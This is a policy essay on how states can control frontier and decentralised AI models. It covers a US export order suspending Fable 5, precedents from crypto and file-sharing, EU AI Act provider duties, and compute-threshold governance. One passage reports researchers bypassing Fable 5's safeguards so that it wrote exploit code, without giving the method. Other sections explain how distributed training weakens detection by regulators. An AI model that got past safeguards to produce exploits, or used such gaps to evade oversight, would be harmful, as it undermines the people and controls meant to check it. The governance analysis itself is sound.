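On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version of the model. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. According to National Law Review (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier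 model.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model.

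Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick that revealed minor vulnerabilities. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tested eight other models and that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order did very little to make this capability unavailable, because one of the eight was a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. A programming version of that model was released under a permissive licence the same week.

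Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on the release of future models, according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This gave the government some influence over those models too.

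### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one that covered every foreigner.

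Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under a further rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule applies only if the company releases the technology, and someone who chats with Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or source code.

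The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on millions of answers from a better one. But the essay points out that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover finished programs.

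Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the order's legal basis more plausible, though he also doubts that remote use is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. According to The Next Web (2026), the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later.

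Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, before any court could consider these questions. A company with offices, staff and large customers in a country will usually comply with that country's government first and argue afterwards, so even a legally weak order can work.

### What could the same order do to other models?

Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The US government could therefore send a similar letter to an American company that was about to publish a model. After publication it would be too late, because export rules exclude published software. The US rule of January 2025 that would have controlled some companies' weights also exempted published ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still work at the right chokepoints,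 even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

If the developer is foreign, the US government has to pressure Americans who host or use the model. Lawfare reports that during 2026 the Treasury secretary called sanctions over Chinese open models an option, and that making companies liable for hosting them was also discussed. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned against broad restrictions. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but argues that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

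The order gave people who want AI beyond government control a simple example, and suppliers of open models quickly used it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, and the Japanese company Sakana promised freedom from export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat all three as responses to the order, but only the timing and marketing can have been, since a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues more generally that an export control works only on something that exists in one place.

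A single state can do more to hinder the development of a new model than to stop people using a published one. Z.ai and Moonshot are companies with known addresses, and they need chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that new US limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres could delay Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027.

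A token network like the one behind Covenant-72B would be vulnerable during training. If its organiser were an American company, it could receive the same letter as Anthropic. It would probably have to stop for the same reason, because it could not check the nationality of participants in a run that anyone can join. The law might fit this case better, since each participant holds a full replica and those abroad therefore receive the weights themselves. However, an organiser that had already published those weights could rely on the exception for published software. Participants outside the United States would still have their replicas and could continue without the organiser, but they would need somebody to run the validator and a way to get paid.

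If a model's weights are split among many participants, there might be no single recipient for an "is informed" letter. The government would have to find every participant in the country and order each one to stop. If the machines abroad still held every part of the model between them, the network would keep running with less capacity. American users could lose access, while users in Brazil might only get slower answers.

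### Where can a state apply pressure?

Even a network without a headquarters depends on people and companies that a state may be able to find and compel. The table compares these people and companies for three older networks and for Covenant-72B's training run.

| Point of contact | Bitcoin mining in China | Tornado Cash | File-sharing | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and operators | Owners of mining sites | Its three founders | People who ran the sites | Covenant AI's staff, the validator, contributors |
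| Companies and foundations | Electricity suppliers | None with full control | Napster, LimeWire | Covenant AI, the Opentensor Foundation |
| Hosting and code | Buildings that housed the machines | GitHub, the website's host | Data centres, internet providers | Cloudflare, sites that host the weights |
| Payments and exchanges | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | The issuer of a digital dollar | Advertisers, card companies | Exchanges that trade TAO |
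| Users | Traders | Anyone subject to US sanctions law | People who shared files | Anyone who downloaded the model |

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In early 2021, China had more Bitcoin miners than any other country. On 21 May, a committee of its central government called for a crackdown, and provinces then shut mines down. Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydroelectric power, told electricity companies in June to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. In September, national authorities declared cryptocurrency trading illegal and confirmed that mining had to end.

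The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates miners' locations using data from some of the large pools in which they work together. It estimates that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July. The network's total capacity roughly halved between mid-May and early July.

Bitcoin kept working. The network is designed to add a block of transactions every ten minutes. If half the miners disappear, a block takes about twenty minutes until the software makes the mining puzzle easier. The software adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks at normal speed. On 3 July it cut the difficulty by 28%, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history, and by the end of the year total mining capacity was back near its earlier peak.

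Much of the mining moved abroad. Between April and August, the US share rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity and cut off its miners in January 2022, so another country could still cut off miners who had left the first.

Some miners probably never left China. In September 2021 the country reappeared in Cambridge's data with 22% of the world's Bitcoin mining, more than new mines could have supplied in a month. The researchers suspected that miners had been hiding their location. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China's share was about 14%. A powerful state that controlled the electricity supply had shut down most of a large industry within two months, but could not keep it shut.

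Bitcoin's machines are interchangeable, which made this recovery easier. A network that splits a model's weights across machines could survive a similar loss if machines in other countries still held copies of every part.

AI hardware is harder to move than mining machines. A mining machine needs cheap electricity and very little bandwidth, so it can run almost anywhere with a power line. Contributors to Covenant-72B needed data-centre servers and fast connections. Those servers cost far more than mining machines, and the United States requires licences to export them to some countries. Chinese miners could move their machines and start earning again a few weeks later, but many owners of AI servers could not.

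### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount into a pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The service runs on smart contracts, which are programs that the Ethereum blockchain's computers execute automatically. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their ability to change the main contracts.

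The US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use its contracts. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Critics replied that $7 billion was close to all the money that had ever passed through it, and that much of that money was legitimate.

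Companies connected to Tornado Cash reacted almost immediately. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed the project and suspended its developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the funds it could reach, and the mixer's website went offline. Deposits fell by 68% in the 30 days after the announcement, according to the analytics company Chainalysis.

The contracts themselves kept working for anyone who knew how to reach them. Some of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, but others accepted them. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that operators who intended to comply with the sanctions made 46% of blocks, and that this increased the average wait for the affected transactions by 85%. A block arrives every 12 seconds, so the longer wait was only a small nuisance.

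In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. The law allows sanctions on property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that the contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

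The same reasoning did not protect the developers. Dutch investigators had arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the Treasury's announcement. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted his co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. US prosecutors stressed that the founders had still controlled and made money from parts of the service, such as the website. The third founder, Roman Semenov, remained at large.

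The case might encourage someone who publishes weights and then gives up all control, but it is much less encouraging for a co-owned model. The sanctions failed in court because nobody owned the contracts, whereas Long's plan depends on people owning shares they can sell. If a foreign government or criminal group bought some of those shares, the US Treasury could argue that the model was property the law covers. No court has considered this argument for an AI model.

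A smart contract is a tiny program that thousands of computers already run as part of their normal work. Ethereum's computers cannot run a large language model this way, so a comparable AI service would need people to buy GPUs and keep them running. It would be easier for a state to find and intimidate those people than to shut down a smart contract.

### File-sharing

Napster, the first widely popular service for sharing music, kept the songs on its users' computers but ran a central index of who had what. Record companies sued, and Napster shut down in July 2001 after an American appeals court ruled largely in the companies' favour.

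Later services did without a central index, but still had companies behind them. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes software with the aim of promoting copyright infringement, even if it never sees the files. A court used similar reasoning against LimeWire and ordered it to disable its software in October 2010. The market researcher NPD found that the share of American internet users who downloaded music through such services fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010. LimeWire's closure explains only part of the fall, because legal music services also improved.

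The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that points people to files on other people's computers, was much harder to remove. Police seized its servers in May 2006, but it was back within three days. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men connected with the site, but it stayed online. Another raid in December 2014 took it offline for almost eight weeks.

Britain's High Court ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who hadn't. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone led to no measurable increase in the use of legal services, apparently because people switched to other piracy sites. The two larger rounds, which made many alternatives inconvenient at once, increased the use of paid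 legal services by between 7% and 12%.

Suing individual users was less successful. American record companies took legal action against about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, then announced that they would stop. The lawsuits were unpopular, and because millions of people shared files, each of them faced little risk of being sued.

Model weights can spread the same way pirated films do. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had shared the weights publicly through BitTorrent, the system The Pirate Bay relies on. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but could not get every copy taken down.

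Whether people can run a copied model depends on its size. A state trying to suppress a model like Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a gaming graphics card, would face much the same problem as the film industry does with piracy. Many people could also store a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few have the data-centre server needed to run it.

Users' impatience also helps the state. Many people gave up file-sharing because paid streaming was quicker and easier, and most people who use AI also want an answer in seconds. Legal hosted models can answer that quickly, while a chain of home computers takes minutes to write a page. Slowness is less of a deterrent for the most dangerous uses, because somebody who wants a banned model to search for software vulnerabilities can leave it running overnight.

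### Who is responsible when there is no company?

Some blockchain projects call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members hold tokens, vote on changes to shared software and often control a common fund. They may never have registered a company or signed a contract, but American courts have been willing to treat such groups as bodies that people can sue.

In 2021 the founders of a trading service called bZx handed control of it to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, accused the DAO of offering illegal trading and delivered its lawsuit through the help chat on the group's website. In December 2022 a federal judge in California accepted this delivery as valid and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so in June 2023 the court issued a default judgment that imposed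 a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website to close.

Private lawsuits have gone further and targeted the members. Californian law defines a partnership as two or more people carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they intended to form one. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), customers who lost money in a $55 million theft sued people and companies involved in the project. The judge let the case proceed against several of them, reasoning that holders of tokens with voting rights could be partners.

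In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the judge allowed claims against three investment firms because the plaintiff alleged that they had taken an active part in running the DAO. He dismissed the claims against a fourth because the complaint did not show that it had done so. Buying tokens alone may therefore not be enough to make somebody a partner.

These rulings are weaker than they sound, because *Sarcuni* and *Lido* decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue, and Ooki DAO lost because it did not appear in court. Legislatures can also change the liability rules. Since July 2024, Wyoming has let some decentralised groups without a profit motive register as a special association that protects members from personal liability. In return, the group becomes a legal entity with duties of its own.

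Co-ownership of an AI model closely fits the definition of a partnership. The participants in Long's plan would own the model together, earn money from it and approve changes collectively. A court in California could well call them partners, and a victim could then try to collect the entire loss from the richest one within reach. A TAO holder who had no vote and took no part in training Covenant-72B would be much less likely to count as a partner.

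A judgment also has to be enforced. An American court can order the seizure of a partner's American bank account, but it needs foreign courts to cooperate if the partner and the money are elsewhere. A network's most respectable members, such as universities and large companies, could leave to avoid liability, while anonymous participants in uncooperative countries stay.

### Who is a provider under EU law?

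The European Union's AI Act puts most of the duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider". This is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. The provider may be a person, a company, a public authority or some "other body", and need not charge for the model. Providers based anywhere in the world are covered if they supply a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and uploading the weights to a public website can count as supplying it.

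Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, if a consortium develops a model and places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be. Covenant AI would probably be the provider of Covenant-72B, because it directed the training run and released the model under its own name, while contributors only supplied computing. The guidelines are less useful for a network that has no coordinator. The phrase "other body" in the AI Act's definition of a provider might be broad enough to cover such a network, but the Commission would still need a person or organisation to contact.

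Providers of open models do not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. This exemption applies if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider publishes the weights and basic information about it. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It also would not cover a split-weights model, however many people own it, because its weights are withheld from everyone.

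Someone who modifies a model may also become a provider. The guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, that would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or further training on some 370 billion tokens. Covenant AI's own chat version used 14.8 billion. Almost nobody who fine-tunes a large model on a small budget will reach this threshold, so most people who adapt open models won't have a provider's duties under the Act. Those who do reach it are responsible only for their changes. Someone who builds a product from the model may still have separate duties for that product.

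A developer might also try to stay outside the law by excluding the EU from its licence. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The Commission can then deal with that company, even if the original developer is anonymous or refuses to answer.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers suit a company with European customers, but a recall cannot delete copies of open weights, and a fine has little effect on a network with no bank account.

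The Act normally requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact, but it exempts open models without systemic risk, such as Covenant-72B. If one of these models caused harm, the authorities would have to start with the European companies that host it or sell products built on it.

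## Do rules based on computing power still work when training is spread out?

Laws based on the total computing used to train a model still apply when training is spread out, because the total is the same wherever the machines are. Rules that depend on finding large data centres are much less effective against a network of small sites. Limits on the sale of advanced chips are weakened the least, because a network still needs those chips to train a large model.

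### Why regulators chose computing power

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power to train a model. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Once somebody has published an algorithm or a collection of text, anyone can copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Computing power comes from physical chips, which a state can treat a little like uranium. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that help:

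- It is *detectable*. A frontier run takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings the size of several football fields with their own power and cooling. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.
- It is *excludable*. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another.
- It is *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each type is.
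- Its supply is *concentrated*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, therefore recommends using a threshold to pick out models for closer examination. It notes that developers can estimate the computing power before they start training, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

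### What the thresholds count

The table lists the main thresholds, including two from a US executive order of 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Does it matter where the machines are? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | No | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations in total | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations in total | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
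| US order 14110, for models | 10²⁶ operations in total | No | Revoked |
| US order 14110, for clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Yes, they had to be in one data centre | Revoked |

The European total counts all the computing power a developer uses to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating artificial training text. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the law the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI. New York's date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

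In California, a developer who spreads a training run of 10²⁶ operations over twenty sites is in the same legal position as one who uses a single site. The revoked US order was easier to avoid by splitting up hardware, because its reporting duty for clusters applied only to machines in one data centre. The same chips in several buildings might not have counted.

Decentralised runs are still well below all of these figures. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. If the largest decentralised runs grow between 5-fold and 20-fold a year, one could cross the EU threshold one to two years after Covenant-72B and California's after about two to three. These estimates are rough because the growth rates come from a handful of projects.

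A decentralised model that crosses the EU's threshold might be weaker than the threshold suggests. If training across thousands of replicas takes six times as much computing as training in a data centre, a decentralised run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model that a data centre could train with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU would then presume that the model posed a systemic risk, even though it was no more capable than many models below the threshold.

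California's definitions fit a network with an organiser better than one without. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started its training, and has used or intends to use the required amount of computing, set at 10²⁶ operations. Somebody who lends one server has not used that much, but an organiser who started the whole run might qualify. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, far more than a project like Covenant AI is likely to earn. A smaller frontier developer would still have to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can check who is covered.

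### Which of the four properties survive?

Spreading out training reduces detectability most. A company that links several data centres still needs large buildings and a lot of fibre, but a participant in Covenant-72B needed only a server. Satellite images can reveal a giant campus, but not which ordinary buildings contain a server. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, can look more closely. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But that figure comes from cooperative settings, and accuracy falls when the training is spread across several providers.

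Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that spreading out training could weaken rules that depend on finding large clusters.

However, an open network can't easily hide its existence, because it has to tell strangers how to join, and officials can read the same instructions. The Covenant-72B training run also left a list of participants' IDs on a public blockchain. A state could therefore know that a run was under way, and roughly how large it was, without knowing where most of the machines were.

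Owners of individual machines can still switch them off or turn away customers, but no one can exclude users from the network as a whole. A state has more influence before the manufacturer ships the chips.

Anyone can also still estimate how much computing went into a model trained this way. For Covenant-72B, the published numbers of weights and tokens are enough. It is less clear which work should count towards a threshold. In an average round, the model used updates from only about 70% of the active participants. If the others also did a full share of training, the network did up to 44% more computing than the finished model reflects. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there was no agreed standard for measuring training computing, even for ordinary runs.

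Regulators can't easily check how much computing power a training run used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means to verify them. Decentralisation makes this worse, because there may be no participant with records of the whole run.

Decentralised training doesn't create new chip factories, so the supply of chips remains as concentrated as it was. This concentration gives governments influence over future sales, but much less over the millions of chips already in use. China is also building its own chip industry to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

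### Are compute thresholds becoming obsolete?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2025) that distributed training would change "the politics of compute" if it worked. AI policy researchers disagree about how much.

In autumn 2024, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that thresholds would not last. He wrote that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers startups it was meant to spare. But if legislators raise the threshold, it will miss small models, which keep getting better because developers learn to use computing more efficiently.

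This could happen quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. Over three years, that is four doublings, or a factor of 16. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would then need about 6 × 10²³, only slightly more than Covenant-72B used.

This dilemma exists even if all training takes place in one building. Decentralised training adds the problem that a developer can hide the scale of a run by dividing it among several data centres. Ball is especially worried about laws that make data-centre owners check a customer's identity only above a certain amount of computing, since each owner sees only part of the run. The argument is weaker against the European and Californian thresholds, because dividing the work doesn't reduce a developer's legal duties there, though it makes a violation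 harder to notice.

Ball accepted thresholds as a temporary way to identify the models of a few large companies, and he doubted that millions of home computers would ever train a model together. More broadly, he feared that governments would drive AI development underground by pretending to have more control than they do.

Sastry and colleagues also expect any given level of ability to become cheaper to reach and harder to control. But they argue that if more computing power keeps making models better, the best models will still come from the few developers with the most chips. A threshold that rises with the frontier can therefore serve a law meant to keep the most capable models under scrutiny, but it can't keep a particular dangerous skill, such as attacking computer systems, out of smaller models for long.

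In 2025 Transformer argued that worries about decentralised training were premature, mainly because so few companies had enough computing power. It suggested that cloud companies could share information to catch a customer who split a training run among them. It also warned that reinforcement learning might change this, because it requires machines to exchange less data. INTELLECT-2 supports that warning, although it started from a finished Alibaba model.

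Epoch AI makes the narrower claim that decentralised networks limit which models a law can affect if it can only be enforced in large data centres. At present, a government that relied on such a law could miss a model the size of Covenant-72B, and it could miss larger ones as the networks grew. This matters less while companies such as Moonshot publish stronger models. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more to the spread of capable AI if companies stop releasing their models' weights.

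Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects attempts to govern computing itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports his argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governments could control it only if they had total control over the infrastructure for distributed computing. He considers this unrealistic at best.

Mueller's objection is a strong one against any plan that covers every computer. Sastry and colleagues would instead concentrate on chips designed for AI supercomputers and leave out consumer hardware as far as possible. The objection would become much harder to answer if gaming PCs could train a dangerous model from scratch, but the shortage of hardware makes that unlikely this decade.

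### Do export controls still matter?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Kryś and colleagues expect such controls to stay relevant. Low-communication training reduces how much data machines exchange, but not how many calculations they perform, so a country with few chips remains at a disadvantage. Large companies can also adopt any useful new method.

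They suggest that export controls might also cover the fast links within a server and the speed of a GPU's memory. These matter even in a decentralised run, because the eight GPUs in one of Covenant-72B's servers had to share a replica of the model. Limits on communication between larger groups of chips, however, become less useful as training needs less bandwidth, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls versions built into the chips speculative.

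Export controls also have gaps and drawbacks. Smugglers have moved chips through third countries, though the controls are "mostly successful" according to an assessment cited in the same review. Strict controls can also encourage the targeted country to develop its own chips. Ball observes that the controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to improve decentralised training, which would let them make better use of the chips they have.

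### What regulators could add

Several other measures could help a state find machines or learn about a training run, but none would work for every kind of network.

| Measure | What it would need | Cost to privacy | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | An identity for each chip and a report of every sale | A record of who owns which hardware | Proposal |
| Location checks | Chips that can answer a test message, and servers that send it | The location of the owner's machines | Proposal |
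| Duties on cloud companies | Identity checks, usage records and shared information | Customers' identities and activities | The US order that required checks on foreign customers is no longer in force |
| Whistleblower protection | Insiders who understand what a project is doing | Low, since nobody monitors users routinely | In force in California |
| Cooperation between states | Common rules and a way to check compliance | Depends on what governments share | No general AI verification treaty |

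#### Chip registries

A registry would give each AI chip a unique identity at the factory, and manufacturers, dealers and buyers would report whenever it changed hands. Auditors could then look for missing chips. Few factories can make advanced chips, so it would be difficult to produce many outside the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated such a registry as "near-term" in April 2026, meaning it still needed engineering work but no fundamental research.

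A registry would show who owned the servers in a region even if those servers had no connection to one another. It would not show what they were computing, and it would miss older chips unless their owners declared them. MIRI's *Summary* of its research describes a paper in which Peter Barnett urges governments to track existing chips as well as new ones, before hardware becomes too widespread.

The hardest choice is whether a registry should include gaming cards. Sastry and colleagues ask how far it could exempt small-scale consumers, because a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse ownership records. An exemption would protect millions of ordinary buyers but also leave out the machines that volunteers could use in a network like Pluralis's.

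#### Location checks

A location check estimates how far away a chip is from the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the message goes both ways. Checks from several servers narrow down the location. One estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is that a system with several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, and some existing Nvidia chips could support the method.

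This could help the United States notice that a chip sold to one country had ended up in another, but it would do little about a decentralised run whose participants all bought their chips legally and kept them in the country where they were sold.

Some proposals would go further and let an authority disable chips remotely. Countries that import chips would probably object to giving the United States, or any other chip-producing country, that power. A criminal who gained access to the shutdown system could also cause enormous damage. Developing the hardware could take up to four years, and another four might pass before enough chips had it.

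#### Duties on cloud companies

Cloud companies already know who pays them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. They could count a customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reached a set share of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. This would cover participants in a decentralised run who rented their servers, but not those who used their own.

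Each company sees only its own customers, so somebody would have to combine the companies' records to recognise a training run split between them. Kryś and colleagues consider this information sharing necessary but say work on it is progressing too slowly. Sharing records could expose trade secrets, and European privacy law makes it harder to transfer customer data to the United States. Sastry and colleagues add that a central collection of records would attract spies. A high reporting threshold would protect most customers' privacy but miss small contributors to a large run.

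#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a secret training run even when inspectors don't. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, among other countermeasures, and California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and, from 2027, requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

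This approach suits a company that spreads its training over several sites. In an open network, most contributors may know little more than the public instructions. They are also not usually the organiser's employees, so a law that protects employees might not protect them.

#### Cooperation between states

A single country can register chips and regulate cloud companies within its borders, but participants in a training run can rent servers elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the Financial Action Task Force as one possible template. Its member countries adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance, without a new treaty for every measure. Governments could use a similar arrangement to agree on identity checks and exchange warnings about large training runs.

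A stronger agreement might include inspections, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can check a data centre using existing technology, but they can't visit thousands of homes. Methods that might prove how much training a chip had done were still being researched in April 2026. MIRI urges the United States and China to share information before AI becomes harder to govern.

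Governments could also use distributed training. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) examines whether European countries could combine their scattered computing to train frontier models, and identifies political coordination as one of three bottlenecks, along with electricity and chip supply. Such a joint project would be much easier to supervise than an open network, because the governments could agree in advance on the sites, the inspections and who had the authority to stop the run.
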